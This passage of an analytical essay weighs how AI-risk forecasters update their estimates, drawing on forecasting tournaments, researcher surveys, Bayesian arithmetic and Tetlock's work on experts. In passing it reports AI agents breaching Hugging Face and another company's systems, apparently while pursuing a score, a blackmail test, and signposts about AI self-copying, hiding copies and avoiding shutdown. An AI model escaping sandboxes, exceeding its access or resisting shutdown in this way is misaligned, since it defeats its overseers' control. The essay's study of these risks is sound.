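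Another of the six had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover". The study defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left eight billion people alive and prosperous would not count. The sceptics' 0.12% therefore covers fewer outcomes than most people's p(doom), and some sceptics might have given a higher figure for a permanent loss of human power.

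The same eleven people had answered in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. All their estimates were below 1% then, but the highest in April 2023 was 3%. At least one sceptic had therefore moved out of the near-zero range before the study began, unless the estimates rose only because collapse had been added to the question. Some upward drift was likely anyway, because if you choose people who gave very low numbers once, a few will usually give higher ones the next time.

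### Why the two groups still disagreed

The sceptics weren't relying on AI staying weak. They were as confident as the concerned group that it would outperform people at nearly all economically important work by 2100. If we divide each group's final estimate by its probability of such AI, we get a rough figure for the danger once it exists:

sceptics: 0.0012 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

concerned: 0.20 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

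The groups differed by a factor of about 170, and almost all of that difference came from what they thought would happen after AI had become very capable. This breakdown is rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other.

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, participants disagreed about how long AI would take to far exceed human abilities in every domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about whether killing everyone would stay difficult, which is Marcus's point about islands and the far north. Some sceptics added that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as intelligence, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

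Asking about the death of everyone, rather than a less extreme outcome, doesn't explain most of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. When the Institute asked instead about the deaths of more than 60% of humanity, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%.

These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither is a safe guide to AI. Slow change is a sensible default, but assuming it had just led the superforecasters to underestimate AI progress. The mammal comparison is limited because humans design AI systems and can test them first, whereas the mammals had no such control over humans.

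Over the next thousand years, the two groups nearly agreed. The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome at 30%, where the outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. If they had spread that evenly over the millennium, the years from 2023 to 2100 would have accounted for

30% × 77/1000 ≈ 2.3%

which is about twenty times their figure for an existential catastrophe, though it covers much milder disasters too. Like Ng with his crowded Mars, many of them seem to have thought the danger real but distant.

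They also didn't treat a low estimate as a reason to ignore the problem. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. Andreessen's estimate is not very far from theirs, but he concludes that nobody should slow AI down.

### Signposts for 2030

The participants and the Institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas for signposts, which the study called cruxes. A good crux was a question that would have an answer by 2030 and that could be expected to change people's estimates a lot. The study gives an example of what a fairly informative one would look like for a sceptic who starts at 1%. It has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic goes up to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, down to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is the original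 estimate:

0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

A consistent forecaster can't expect to become more worried on average, because that expectation would be a reason to be more worried already. So a sceptic who would raise their estimate sharply after a bad event should lower it a little if the event doesn't occur.

One of the most informative questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Most of their disagreement was about things that nobody would be able to observe by 2030.

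Sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities in the real world. The signposts they ranked highest involved lethal technologies and AI that sought power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak signposts for both groups. So we shouldn't expect the longer time horizons METR measured or the new mathematical proofs to have moved these sceptics much, even if they found them impressive.

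Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have noticed something new. But if every sceptic waits for the others, evidence that each privately finds troubling may not change anyone's stated estimate.

By December 2026, AI systems had at most partly met METR's signpost. On LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary had asked which of several definitions would count. The reader considered one much harder than the rest because it required an AI that could infiltrate secured, private computing clusters and run there in a decentralised way, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into another company's systems, but this falls far short of setting up copies that keep running after someone switches off the original. METR's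 time horizons measure something else, so they don't settle whether AI systems have met the signpost.

The breach fits the sceptics' other signpost, harmful power-seeking, better, although a sceptic could answer that the agents were aiming for a good score rather than power.

### The Institute's panel in 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published that spring, gave the results of the first repeat of a question from the panel's first round. The report was mainly about when advanced AI will arrive, and someone can come to expect it sooner without becoming more worried. For example, the 2023 sceptics could have moved their forecasts forward to expect powerful AI by 2040 and still thought it harmless.

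The panel's next round, which closed on 10 June 2026, was about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used the threshold from the 2022 tournament, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. In 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks.

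The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. If experts consider rapid progress the most dangerous case, their overall estimates can't exceed their estimates for that case, so the panel's overall median for 2100 should be at most 10%. The AI experts in the tournament had said 12%. Four years of fast progress apparently hadn't made experts more pessimistic, although the two groups had different members and the difference is small.

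These figures show how much a risk estimate can depend on how fast the forecaster expects AI to progress. Experts who gave these answers would become several times more worried if they came to expect the rapid scenario, even if they changed their minds about nothing else. The figures are not p(doom) estimates, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity could leave seven billion survivors. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because society has less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill so many people, which is close to LeCun's argument about early, survivable failures.

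Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as causes. So superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk don't come from a general belief that AI is safe.

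The panel also gave roughly even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Institute didn't count this, because Anthropic had already released them. A fixed definition makes answers comparable, but it can exclude events close to what most people had in mind.

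The Hugging Face breach came a month later, so it can't have influenced any of these forecasts.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023. Each researcher who was asked about extinction saw one of three versions of the question. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second added a limit of 100 years, and the third asked only about cases in which people had failed to control advanced AI.

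The first version of the question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The version with the time limit had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. The version about loss of control had a median of 10%. One person could not consistently give all three median answers, because losing control of AI is just one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But different people answered each version, and naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

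Other changes in wording can affect answers far more. In a test on the general public connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% under one wording and one in 15 million under another, which used different examples and asked for odds instead of percentages. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered critics' complaint that merely asking researchers about extinction in this way promotes the idea. The critics have a point about the exact figures, but a leading question could still reveal a change in estimates if it stays the same from year to year.

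Neither the median nor the mean shows how many researchers gave near-zero estimates. Suppose five researchers answered

0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%

and another five answered

4%, 5%, 5%, 20% and 47%.

Both groups match the real survey's median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, but two people in the first group gave estimates near zero and nobody in the second did. We can conclude from a median of 5% only that no more than half of the respondents answered 1% or below.

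The next survey was in 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes respondents' expectations as "sooner than we thought". Alexander reports that over half of them gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and that 72% thought researchers should give AI safety a higher priority. In 2023, between 38% and 51% had given a comparable outcome at least 10%, depending on the wording. Researchers had become noticeably more worried if the 2024 figure is for a mildly worded version of the question, but almost nothing had changed if it is for the version about loss of control. Under either wording, fewer than half of the 2024 respondents can have been near zero, but the share could have been anything from a handful to nearly half in both years.

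AI researchers' timelines have changed more clearly than their estimates of the risk. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported that respondents gave even odds to machines outperforming people at every task by 2059, only two years earlier than the date in the 2016 survey. A year later the date was 2047, 12 years earlier, but the median probability of extinction was still 5%.

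### New respondents and old opinions

Even a clear change between two such surveys wouldn't show that anybody had changed their mind. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 50 put the risk near zero and 50 are worried. In the next survey, only 40% put it near zero. Ten sceptics may have become worried, or the original 100 may all think what they thought before and 25 worried newcomers may have joined the field, since 50 out of 125 is also 40%. Sceptics may also have grown tired of the subject and stopped replying.

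Respondents can also change their minds without changing the overall result. If ten sceptics became worried and enough unworried newcomers joined the survey to replace them, the share of estimates near zero would stay the same.

AI research has grown very quickly, so newcomers could easily make up a large part of each new sample. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it also drew its invitees from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in the earlier surveys. Researchers in different branches of AI may view the risk differently, so the wider invitation could change the result even if nobody changed their mind.

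*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It put a version of the 2023 extinction question to people attending an event at Harvard, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. Different wording and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the difference, but people who go to an event about AI risk are probably already unusually worried. The organisers asked the audience again afterwards, which is the right way to detect a change of mind. However, because the mean started at about 50%, we can learn little from this audience about people whose estimates start near zero.

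The eleven sceptics in the Institute's collaboration are much better placed to do that, because they answered a precisely defined question twice and had answered a similar one the year before. They made their last forecasts in that study at the end of May 2023, more than three years before the Hugging Face breach.

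## Whether an unchanged near-zero estimate can be reasonable

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration barely changed their estimates. Whether that was reasonable depends on how far the evidence should have moved them. There is a standard way to work this out, and the answer depends heavily on a person's initial estimate and what they already expected.

### How far evidence should move an estimate

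The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. When new evidence arrives, Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a critic thinks a breach like the one at Hugging Face had a 60% chance of happening if catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 2, so the breach should double the critic's odds of catastrophe.

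Doubling does very little for someone who starts at LeCun's 0.01%. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become 2 to 9,999, which is still only 0.02%. Reaching 1% takes a ratio of

9,999 ÷ 99 = 101

Seven independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds would raise a 1% estimate above 50%, because together they multiply the odds by 128 and reaching 50% takes a factor of 99. Going from 1% to 10% takes a factor of only 11. No evidence can raise Andreessen's estimate of 0%, so we can't infer how he read the events of 2026 from the fact that he hasn't revised it.

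It matters a lot whether the cases are independent. If someone multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each of OpenAI's 19 published cases of misbehaviour, the combined ratio would be about 2,200, and an estimate of 0.01% would rise to 18%. But the cases all came from one company, most of them within two months, and several may have had the same cause. After the first few, anyone would expect more, so the later ones should have ratios close to 1. The combined ratio for all 19 might be 3 or 10.

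Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If the same holds for AI, frequent minor incidents will frighten worried people more than they should, and a highly informative event will change sceptics' estimates less than it should.

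### The case for not moving

Evidence should raise an estimate of catastrophe only if it is more likely when catastrophe is coming than when it isn't. A critic who said in 2023 that AI agents would soon be capable and that companies would contain them badly, but that nothing terrible would follow, might have given a breach like the one in July a 90% chance if no catastrophe was coming and a 99% chance if one was. The ratio of those chances is 1.1, so an estimate of 0.1% should rise to 0.11%. A critic who thought that agents would never exceed their limits might have given the breach a 5% chance if no catastrophe was coming and a 50% chance if one was. That ratio is 10, so the same 0.1% should rise to about 1%.

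LeCun blames the breach on leaky sandboxes. A critic who had always thought the labs were careless could reasonably keep the same estimate after the breach. But LeCun was not predicting carelessness when he said in 2023 that people don't build a system once they realise it is unsafe.

The same reasoning applies to capabilities. The collaboration's sceptics were already 90% sure that very capable AI would exist by 2100. If they became certain of it, their estimates should rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, unless the way it arrived was also evidence about the danger. Progress that astonished the public could therefore reasonably leave their estimates almost unchanged. Pinker's estimate could rise far more because he had doubted that such systems would exist.

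People who already know the arguments also have less to learn from hearing them again. The Harvard event on AI risk raised the average estimate of 89 people by six percentage points, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and those who knew least about the subject beforehand tended to move most. Only two people in the expert group changed their answers, perhaps because the experts already knew the arguments or because they had stopped considering them.

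Critics who haven't heard the arguments for AI risk can't defend an unchanged estimate by saying they have already considered them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may partly be because people who think a danger is silly don't read about it. LeCun and Pinker, however, have argued with well-informed opponents for years.

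Can we tell from a flat record alone that somebody is updating badly? The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, showed that we can't. They measured how much a person's estimate moves by squaring each change and adding up the squares. If the person updates correctly until the truth comes out, that total should on average equal

p × (1 − p)

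where *p* is the first estimate. For 0.01% this is about 0.0001. A single jump from 0.01% to 1% has a squared change of about 0.0001 too, so it would use up the whole expected amount at once. Someone with a sound estimate of 0.01% should hardly ever make such a jump, and most people like that would barely move in their lives.

Too much movement in a forecast is easier to detect than too little. When Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people forecasting world events, the forecasters' estimates moved about 20% more than they should have. But those were volunteers who made frequent forecasts, and a famous professor defending a published opinion may change their estimate too little.

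### Worry that people can see coming

In a May 2023 essay on predictable updating, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people who can foresee being more worried later should be more worried now. He had noticed that each time a much better AI model came out, many people who hadn't been worried became worried. Better models were easy to predict, and he thought many of these people were reacting to something they had already expected. Their reaction would have made sense if the model had surprised them.

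His example used GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose somebody thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

In 2023, when GPT-6 was only a name, the same person might well have said 10%, leaving out a reaction they could have predicted.

This reasoning limits how often a sound estimate can rise. The chance that it will grow *x*-fold should never be more than 1 in *x*. If somebody at 1% had a 20% chance of later being at 10%, those cases alone would bring their average later estimate to at least 2%, so they should already be at 2% or more. By the same rule, a critic at 0.01% has to be at least 99% sure of never reaching 1%. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with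 that estimate should see at most a one in 10,000 chance that evidence will ever move them above 0.2%.

Critics who say that a demonstration would persuade them should check that their current estimate allows for the chance of seeing one. The collaboration's sceptics chose signposts of that kind. Suppose a critic would go to 5% if an AI copied itself onto other people's servers and kept running, and gives this a 10% chance of happening. The critic's estimate now should be at least 0.5%, which is 10% of 5%. A critic who accepts both numbers and still says 0.01% is being inconsistent, whether or not AI is dangerous.

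Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI agents would exist by then. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of about 8% if such agents existed. He realised that he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant if he were actually facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

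A sceptic can reply that fear isn't evidence. People who are afraid of flying know that they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith accepts this, but generally trusts his future self more than his present self because he will have seen more by then. I think the reply justifies discounting the fear someone might feel at a clever chatbot, but not a foreseeable measurement, such as an agent's success at escaping from a sandbox.

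It can also be reasonable to expect to become more worried. Carlsmith gives an example, which he got from Katja Grace, of people on a river in a boat. They think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. When they pass the spot and see no sign, the risk rises to 10%. They expected this rise, and 8% was still the right estimate beforehand. A critic who thinks that powerful AI will probably come and will probably be harmless is in the same position. But the risk in this example rises only from 8% to 10%, so the example would not justify a jump to 50%.

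Unless something like the waterfall applies, people with low estimates should usually expect to become less worried over time, as events confirm their reasons. That prediction is hard to check in the critics' case, because nobody would report it if LeCun went from 0.01% to 0.005%.

Carlsmith also warns against taking tiny numbers too seriously. In an imaginary dialogue, one person asks another for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰, raising the estimate ten-billion-fold without any evidence. Neither number meant much, and the same may be true of LeCun's 0.01%, which a journalist may have supplied. Carlsmith writes that it is "best to just say oops" and correct a careless old estimate at once, even if the size of the correction looks embarrassing.

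### The chance that the argument is wrong

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute identified a different problem with tiny estimates years before anybody asked LeCun for one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an argument for a low risk gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *A* means that it is sound, the full probability is

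P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a critic has an argument that puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and is 99% confident in it. If the argument fails, the critic would put the risk at 10%. Then

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.11%

The result is eleven times the original figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake. A stronger argument that lowered the original figure would barely reduce the result. For the same reason, Andreessen's category argument can't bring his estimate to zero.

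To gauge how often careful arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Not every serious error leads to a retraction, so the true rate of serious errors is higher. Physicists make such errors too, even when lives are at stake. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

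The closest parallel to an AI estimate is the safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven. Some people feared that the collider might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of the same. Physicists used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

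The analysis relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived natural collisions for billions of years. But nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth hadn't survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Max Tegmark, who later debated LeCun, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found this mistake after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected figure was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The mistake made the original figure less trustworthy, but it didn't mean that the danger was real.

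*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself. The physicists could at least rely on well-tested theory. LeCun's argument depends on how engineers and companies will behave with machines that don't exist yet, so 99% confidence in it is generous.

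Doubt about the argument behind an estimate of 0.01% can raise the estimate a great deal but can barely lower it, because it is already close to zero. With an estimate of 40%, an error in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. For extreme pessimists, doubt mostly lowers the estimate. Yudkowsky reportedly puts the probability of doom at 99.5%. If he were 95% sure of his reasoning and would otherwise say 20%, his estimate should be about 95.5%, which would make survival about nine times as likely as his reported estimate implies.

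Another objection is that this reasoning would stop us from ever doing anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that a pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster. A critic might think AI is more like the pencil than like a nuclear bomb and put the risk at 1% if the argument fails, which would make the total only about 0.02%. The total depends heavily on the risk assumed if the argument fails, which is the hardest part to estimate and which critics rarely mention.

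Several independent arguments can lower the estimate much further, because the conclusion holds if any one of them is right. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create black holes, physicists argued that such black holes would decay. They also argued that stable ones could not shed their electric charge, and that if both arguments were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

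LeCun has several arguments too. He thinks AI won't seek power unless somebody designs it to, that gradual progress gives people time to fix mistakes, and that engineers can build in guardrails. If each had a 90% chance of being right, and they were independent, all three would fail only once in a thousand times. With a 10% risk in that case, the total would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10% = 0.01%

So the three arguments together could support his figure. But they all depend on competent engineers having enough time, and a single reckless developer in a hurry could make all three fail. If there is even a 2% chance of that, the total risk is at least 0.2%.

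This argument makes 0% indefensible and 0.01% very hard to defend, but it doesn't rule out every near-zero estimate. A critic who is 90% confident in their case against catastrophe, and who puts the risk at 10% if that case is wrong, can still reasonably estimate 1%.

In *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discourages people from reducing what they don't know to a single number. Its example is a six-sided die with a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides you know nothing about. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET calls the lower figure belief and the upper one plausibility. LeCun may be reporting something like belief when he gives a tiny number, because he knows of almost no route to catastrophe. Readers who take it for the whole probability will assume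 he has ruled out routes he doesn't know about.

### What Tetlock's experts did when they were wrong

People also keep opinions for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the collaboration with the sceptics, spent almost 20 years collecting political experts' forecasts and checking them. Collins reviews the resulting 2005 book in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock sorted the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones. When events surprised them, foxes changed their views by 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. When events went their way, hedgehogs changed their views by 80% of the required amount, as LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, and foxes by about 60%.

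Suppose the events of 2026 should have raised a critic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%. A typical fox would have raised it to only about 0.6%, and a typical hedgehog to about 0.3%. Since few critics give estimates with decimals, a journalist would probably have reported that neither had changed their mind.

Tetlock found that experts explained away their failed forecasts in seven ways. They said the test was unfair, an outside shock had changed the outcome, they had very nearly been right, they were right but too early, nobody can predict the future, theirs was the right mistake to make, or they had just been unlucky. LeCun's claim that OpenAI's poor security caused the breaches resembles the outside-shock excuse. If 2027 passes quietly, people with high estimates can say they were right but too early, and anyone who thinks it is better to be safe than sorry can say theirs was the right mistake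 to make.

Any of these excuses can be true, but Tetlock's experts used them selectively. Almost none of them allowed their rivals the same excuses, and they examined evidence much more strictly when it went against them. Ng's test of GPT-4 and Anthropic's blackmail test were both artificial. Someone who relies on either test and dismisses the other for being artificial is applying the same double standard.

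These findings apply only partly to the critics, because their main forecast, that AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe, hasn't failed so far. Only supporting forecasts have failed, such as Pinker's doubt that larger models would stop making silly mistakes. Nearly all the experts also calculated their odds without allowing for the chance that their own view of the world was wrong, an omission that Ord and colleagues warn about.

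Some of Tetlock's results favour people with low estimates. His experts expected too much change, and simple rules that extended the recent past beat them. In AI, however, the time horizon has recently grown tenfold a year, so extending the recent past means predicting rapid change. Experts also overestimated probabilities when they considered detailed scenarios. When Tetlock asked about the possible break-up of Canada and divided the outcomes into many specific scenarios, the probabilities that experts gave added up to 158% on average. Foxes did even worse, at 209%. People who have spent years imagining ways in which AI could kill everyone may have inflated their estimates in the same way, and the foxes among them may be the most prone to this error.

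*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* found that better-known experts tended to forecast slightly worse. This is a reason to trust LeCun and Pinker slightly less, and Hinton and Yudkowsky too.

### Public commitment

A critic who has mocked an idea for years will find it hard to accept. In an interview for WNYC's *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs usually belong to a political or theoretical movement, whose members help them come up with excuses. In the talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled seeing this at the end of the Cold War. Liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed, advisers on both sides rationalised their wrong predictions.

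People who fear AI also belong to movements, and they may have more to lose by changing their minds. A reader of Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* commented that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, a belief that would be painful to give up. The reader thought a superforecaster could go from 0.1% to 2% or 3% and lose very little.

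Most of the sceptics were anonymous forecasters with no well-known opinion to protect, which makes it more informative that their estimates stayed low. Public commitment therefore can't be the main reason low estimates exist, although it may explain why a particular prominent critic never changes his. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't rule out motivated reasoning in either group. They also saw hints of a personality difference, with the sceptics answering emails and meeting deadlines more reliably, but this doesn't tell us who is right about AI.

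Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty stop more people from changing their minds than respect for their old estimates does. He asks people not to mock those who do. Alexander called Pinker's writing dishonourable. He may have been right about some of it, but he also made it harder for Pinker to move towards his view.

### Money on both sides

LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander notes, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI. Both could lose money if governments came to believe AI might kill everyone. On the other side, AI companies may gain from rules that only they can afford to follow, and safety researchers and campaigners depend on salaries and donations that would shrink if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

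One way to test whether money explains an opinion is to check which came first. Alexander shows that Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology. LeCun was dismissing the danger well before AMI Labs existed, though Meta was already paying him. Neither man seems to have invented his opinion to suit his current company. But money can also keep people from giving up an opinion they formed honestly, and this test can't detect that.

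Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Hinton left Google to warn people about AI. No critic has made a comparable sacrifice to show that he is unworried, but this doesn't count against the critics, because people seldom get the chance to show a lack of worry by giving something up.

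A financial interest makes someone's testimony less informative without making it false. Suppose the founder of an AI company would call the danger negligible 95% of the time if he believed it was, and 80% of the time if he didn't. He is then only about 1.2 times as likely to say it if he believes it, so his statement is weak evidence of what he believes. We learn much more from his arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on who pays him. Pinker has no obvious stake in an AI company and reaches a similar conclusion, so money doesn't explain every near-zero estimate.

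### Telling a sound estimate from a stubborn one

The best defence of an unchanged estimate is that the critic expected what happened, but it is also the easiest to invent afterwards. Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to things that later happened, so a critic's memory isn't enough evidence. A critic has a strong case for keeping their estimate if they wrote in 2025 that agents would probably break into another company within two years and that this wouldn't be alarming, and a much weaker one if they first explained in October 2026 why the breach was unsurprising.

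It also helps to know what would change the critic's mind, and by how much. Readers can use Carlsmith's rule to compare an answer such as "I'd go from 0.2% to 2% if an agent hid its copies from its developers for a month" with the critic's current estimate. If such an event happens, they can also compare the answer with the critic's reaction. A critic with a sound estimate will raise it by about that much, while a stubborn one will argue that the agent wasn't really hiding or that the copies don't count.

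People who worry about AI catastrophe need to pass the same test, which means that reassuring experiments must be able to lower their estimates if disturbing ones can raise them. In 2018 Carlsmith overheard one worried person say that he would accept evidence from experience as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort.

Keeping a conclusion while changing the reasons for it, as Ng has, is also a warning sign. The collaboration's sceptics came closest to passing these tests, because in 2023 they wrote down their estimates and how much particular events would change them. LeCun, Andreessen and Pinker don't appear to have published anything similar.
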